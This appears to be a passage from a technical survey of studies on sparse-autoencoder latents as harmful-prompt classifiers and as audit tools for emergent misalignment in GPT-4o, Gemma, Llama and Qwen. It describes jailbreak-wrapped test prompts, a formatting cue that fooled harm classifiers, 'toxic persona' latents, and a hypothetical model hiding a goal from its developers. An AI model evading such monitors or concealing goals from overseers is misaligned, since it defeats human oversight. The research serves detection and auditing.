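In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such latents help detect harmful prompts. They trained logistic regression classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts about biology. Some classifiers used the latents, with an $L_1$ penalty so that they relied on few of them, and others used the model's raw activations, with an $L_2$ penalty. Both kinds used activations from the middle layer, in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had a million latents.

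The results depended heavily on whether the classifier used only the last token of the prompt or each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With the highest activations, latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic test sets. On a test set called "human", the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations slightly outperformed latents.

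The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The clearest gain came on prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64. The classifier on latents scored 0.96 on these prompts, and the one on raw activations scored 0.90. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation.

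That result came from a dictionary described as the "90% bio mix", which presumably means that 90% of its training text was biology data. If so, it is closer to a domain dictionary than to one trained with light oversampling. Concepts found only in the remaining text become ten times rarer, so a dictionary with a million live latents would learn them only if they appeared about once per 100,000 tokens of broad text, instead of once per million. That may be acceptable for detecting one subject, but not for a general audit.

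Oversampling improved classification on every test set except "human", which would be expected if some of the new latents represent the style of synthetic text. Bricken and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the classifier may overfit to the synthetic prompts because taking the highest activation over the whole prompt gives it about 100 times as many active latents.

They also found a clear case of a classifier relying on style. One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those examples were harmless. Someone asking for dangerous information could use the same formatting, and the researchers showed that it could mislead both kinds of classifier. This flaw in the data would have been harder to see in raw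 activations than in the readable latents.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the dictionary's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the other classifiers. They suspect that $L_1$ shrinkage leaves a small remnant of each active latent in the error, which a linear classifier can scale back up. Good classification from the error therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the concept.

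If the language model was trained with tags that mark human and assistant turns, the text for both the dictionary and the classifier needs those tags too. Adding them to the classifier's data improved performance before any oversampling. The overall recommendation is to treat raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

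Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more negative result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and expected a probe on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the whole activation. A probe on the whole activation can pick up many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and using only a few latents limits this.

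The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from the instruction dataset Alpaca. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The researchers also wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks and turned other harmful prompts into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous request. The shifted set used wrappers that didn't appear in training.

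An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set, by the same measure as in the Anthropic study. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

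The training text was a possible cause, since the Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model had not been trained on conversations. New dictionaries trained on chat data did better, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned from the existing ones, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. This agrees with the Qwen experiment on the refusal direction, where training on chat text also concentrated a concept in fewer latents.

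In a second test, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations and compared them with probes trained on the original ones. The probes on the reconstructions performed worse, and the size of the gap showed that fine-tuning had recovered little of the lost information.

| Dictionary | Loss on training prompts | Loss on test prompts of the same kind | Loss on shifted prompts |
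|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of the loss on shifted prompts. Both reconstructions evidently lack some of the information a probe needs on these prompts, and tests on familiar prompts barely reveal this.

The team then added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them many times in some runs. They also reset some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were all occupied and couldn't adapt. Neither change made a statistically significant difference. One possible reason is that chat data already contains plenty of harmful requests, so a lack of them was no longer limiting the dictionary. But the comparison was noisy, and Smith and colleagues say that a larger probing dataset might have revealed differences.

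The team recommends fine-tuning a dictionary trained on pretraining text with some chat data, because the more elaborate options did no better. Resetting latents also lowered the average score for explaining latents, weighted by how often each latent fires. They suspect the short fine-tuning run left the reset latents undertrained.

### Why the two results differ

The raw-activation baseline scored 0.90 on Anthropic's translated prompts, so latents could improve on it. In the DeepMind test, the baseline linear probe was almost perfect, so no dictionary could have beaten it by a measurable amount. That test can show that latents lose information, but it can't rule out that they would help on a harder task.

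The information also sits in different places. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma seems to concentrate information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn, so searching the whole prompt for the highest activation added little. In the biology prompts, the evidence may be spread over many tokens, which favours this search. A better baseline might remove even this advantage, since Smith and colleagues cite work in which probes that learn which tokens to attend to did as well as latents scored by their highest activation.

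Harmful intent may also be hard to capture with a single latent. Whether a request is harmful depends on the rules of whoever labels it, and the model may represent harmfulness as a mixture of many concepts. If so, more training text about harmful requests would produce more specific latents for weapons, fraud or abuse, but not one for harm in general. Biological weapons are a narrower subject, and Anthropic was looking for several latents related to it.

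Other evidence mostly supports DeepMind's findings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on SAE latents with simple alternatives on 113 text classification tasks. The latents gave no consistent advantage, even when examples were few or labels were wrong. Smith and colleagues also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. After its own results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

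### Finding what nobody specified

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests start from a known concept. For example, someone decides to detect harmful intent, collects labelled examples and compares detectors. A supervised probe has an advantage there because it is trained on the labels. A dictionary learns without labels and gives researchers a list of latents to search, so it can reveal concepts they would not have thought to label. Peng and colleagues point to studies that use latents to find which concepts predict engagement with news headlines, or which concepts a model represents while it does addition.

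Smith and colleagues accept part of this. They still value dictionaries for exploring unexplained behaviour, and used one to debug their own dataset. One latent separated their harmful and harmless examples well because it responded to question marks, and only the Alpaca data contained questions. They fixed the data before training any probe, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws, such as reading the pretraining text that most activates a linear probe.

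The LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also concedes that the negative results matter little to someone who wanted SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but argues that they make SAEs much less useful for practical tasks.

Oversampling text about biological weapons requires someone to choose that subject in advance, and if they have labelled examples of it, a probe usually takes fewer resources. Oversampling is more useful when the subject is known but its parts are not, as when Anthropic's new latents separated modifying a pathogen from dispersing it. An auditor looking for unforeseen behaviour needs broad training data, and text about a chosen danger displaces other text. Adding ordinary chat data is a compromise, since it increases the share of data showing the assistant's behaviour without anyone having to predict which behaviour will matter.

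### Emergent misalignment and a pretraining-only dictionary

The best test of discovery comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a dictionary to find what such fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o.

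They trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations over 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, in windows of 1,024 tokens. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. The training text included neither conversations from the chat model nor misaligned output. They then ran the chat model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked latents by how much their average activation rose. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when amplified or suppressed.

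The strongest latent, which the team calls "toxic persona", responds in web text to quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model the team tested from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

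A broad dictionary therefore did find the important latent, at least with this many latents and tokens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that, in the same dictionary, the latent whose activation fell most in misaligned models is the one that fires most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The dictionary learned this latent from web text, where it represents instructional, explanatory writing, and the chat model uses the same direction for its default persona.

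The researchers found this connection only by looking at which chat tokens activated the latent. An auditor would not have learned it from the latent's label on web documents. A dictionary trained without conversations can therefore be useful for auditing a chat model, but someone has to run it on conversations to interpret it.

Wang and colleagues also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows what the problem is. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor reading the descriptions of those 100 could plausibly have noticed them.

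They give several reasons why this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, which was frequent and simple to grade. They could compare the model before and after a brief fine-tuning run, and the run's narrow data made the misaligned latents likely to stand out. Researchers couldn't make the same comparison for a model that acquired a hidden goal gradually over months of training. Longer training might also create directions that the original dictionary doesn't cover.

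### Adding misaligned text to the mix

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, looked for similar latents in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They expected these latents to depend on the assistant's persona, so they trained sparse autoencoders on about 70% Pile text, 30% LMSYS conversations and 0.5% misaligned text (insecure code and bad medical advice). Each dictionary had 131,072 latents and was trained on 500 million activations from the original, well-behaved model.

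Half a percent of the mix is about 2.5 million tokens of misaligned text. By the frequency relation, a concept needs to appear about 3,800 times in the whole mix to have an even chance of getting a latent. Anything that occurs once per 650 tokens of the misaligned text reaches that threshold, and many habits of style occur at least that often.

To find out which part of the training data mattered, Arditi and Chen trained three more dictionaries on layer 11 of Llama: one on the mix without the misaligned text, one on conversations only and one on the Pile only. For each dictionary, they took the 200 latents closest in direction to the change caused by fine-tuning, amplified them one at a time and measured how far the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice questions shifted towards the misaligned option. The Pile dictionary had substantially fewer latents with a strong effect. The dictionary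 trained without misaligned text worked well.

This suggests that chat data helped and that the misaligned text was unnecessary, but Arditi and Chen are not very confident in the comparison. They trained one dictionary per mix, so the result includes variation between seeds. The method also favours chat data because it measures the change at the last token of the prompt template, just before the assistant's reply. Plain Pile documents contain no such position, so a dictionary trained on them has to represent it with latents learned from other positions. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over all the tokens after the system message.

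Width may explain the rest of the disagreement with the GPT-4o result. OpenAI's dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the Llama one, so by the frequency relation it could cover concepts 16 times rarer. It also trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. A persona that appears once per million tokens of web text would probably have a latent in the OpenAI dictionary but not in the Llama one, unless chat data made it more common.

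### General dictionaries on the same task

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models. They used the dictionaries of Arditi and Chen for Llama and Qwen, and the public Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which were not trained for this purpose, for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. They read the descriptions of the 200 latents whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most, and picked candidates from these. Then they amplified each candidate in a well-behaved model and counted misaligned answers, keeping only settings where at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

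| Model | Dictionary width | Candidates tested | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

The two general dictionaries gave the strongest latents. The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ and Gemma may be easier to push into misalignment. Each rate comes from 240 answers, so a rate of 35% has a standard error of at least 3 percentage points, and each is the best of many attempts. Gemma 3's dictionary is also a doubtful example of a general one, because Gemma Scope 2's chat versions were trained further on conversations. Gemma 2's is a clearer example, because none of the Gemma Scope dictionaries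 were trained on conversations. Its strongest latents responded to grandiose declarations, rigid views about gender and rallying rhetoric, all of which are easy to find on the web.

To check this, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of these latents across the four models. The top documents were mostly opinion posts and descriptions of fictional characters, with recurring themes of villains, domination and manipulation. Much of the text that activates "misaligned" latents is therefore ordinary web text, which helps explain why dictionaries trained without any misaligned data can contain them.

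Finding the right latents still took judgement. Most of the 400 latents that shifted had no obvious connection to misalignment, and the size of the shift didn't predict which ones would cause it. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues compared the two methods, latents chosen by description produced an average of 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers, compared with at most 0.2% for random latents from the same lists. But the researchers favoured descriptions that mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, which earlier work had already linked to misalignment. An auditor who doesn't know what the problem looks like lacks that guide and may overlook a latent whose description seems harmless.

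There is good evidence that these latents detect misalignment caused by synthetic data, but much less evidence that they detect misalignment from other causes. The fine-tuning sets that reliably cause emergent misalignment are synthetic. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on lightly cleaned versions of the human-written web documents that most activated some of these latents, the models became incoherent but rarely misaligned. Fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers at acceptable coherence. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent was barely active in models they had fine-tuned on human-written data.

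### Reading an audit that finds nothing

The training data matters most when an audit fails to find a latent. Wang and colleagues give the source of their training text, the number of tokens, the window length and the dictionary width, so a reader can work out what the dictionary was likely to miss. By the frequency relation, a dictionary with 2.1 million live latents has an even chance of covering a concept that appears about once per 2 million tokens. If some of the latents were dead, the concept would have to appear more often to have the same chance.

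Suppose an auditor ran the same dictionary on a new model and found no latent for concealing a goal from its developers. If the model represents concealment with the same direction it uses for fictional liars in web text, the auditor should look among latents for fiction, with labels that don't mention AI. If the model's own concealment has a separate direction, that direction may occur in none of the 136 billion training tokens, and the concept would stay in the reconstruction error however wide the dictionary was. The auditor could check by training a probe, but this requires examples of the model concealing something. Training a residual dictionary on the model's own transcripts, as described for specialised subjects, needs no labels, but it can learn the concept only if the model conceals something often enough in those transcripts.
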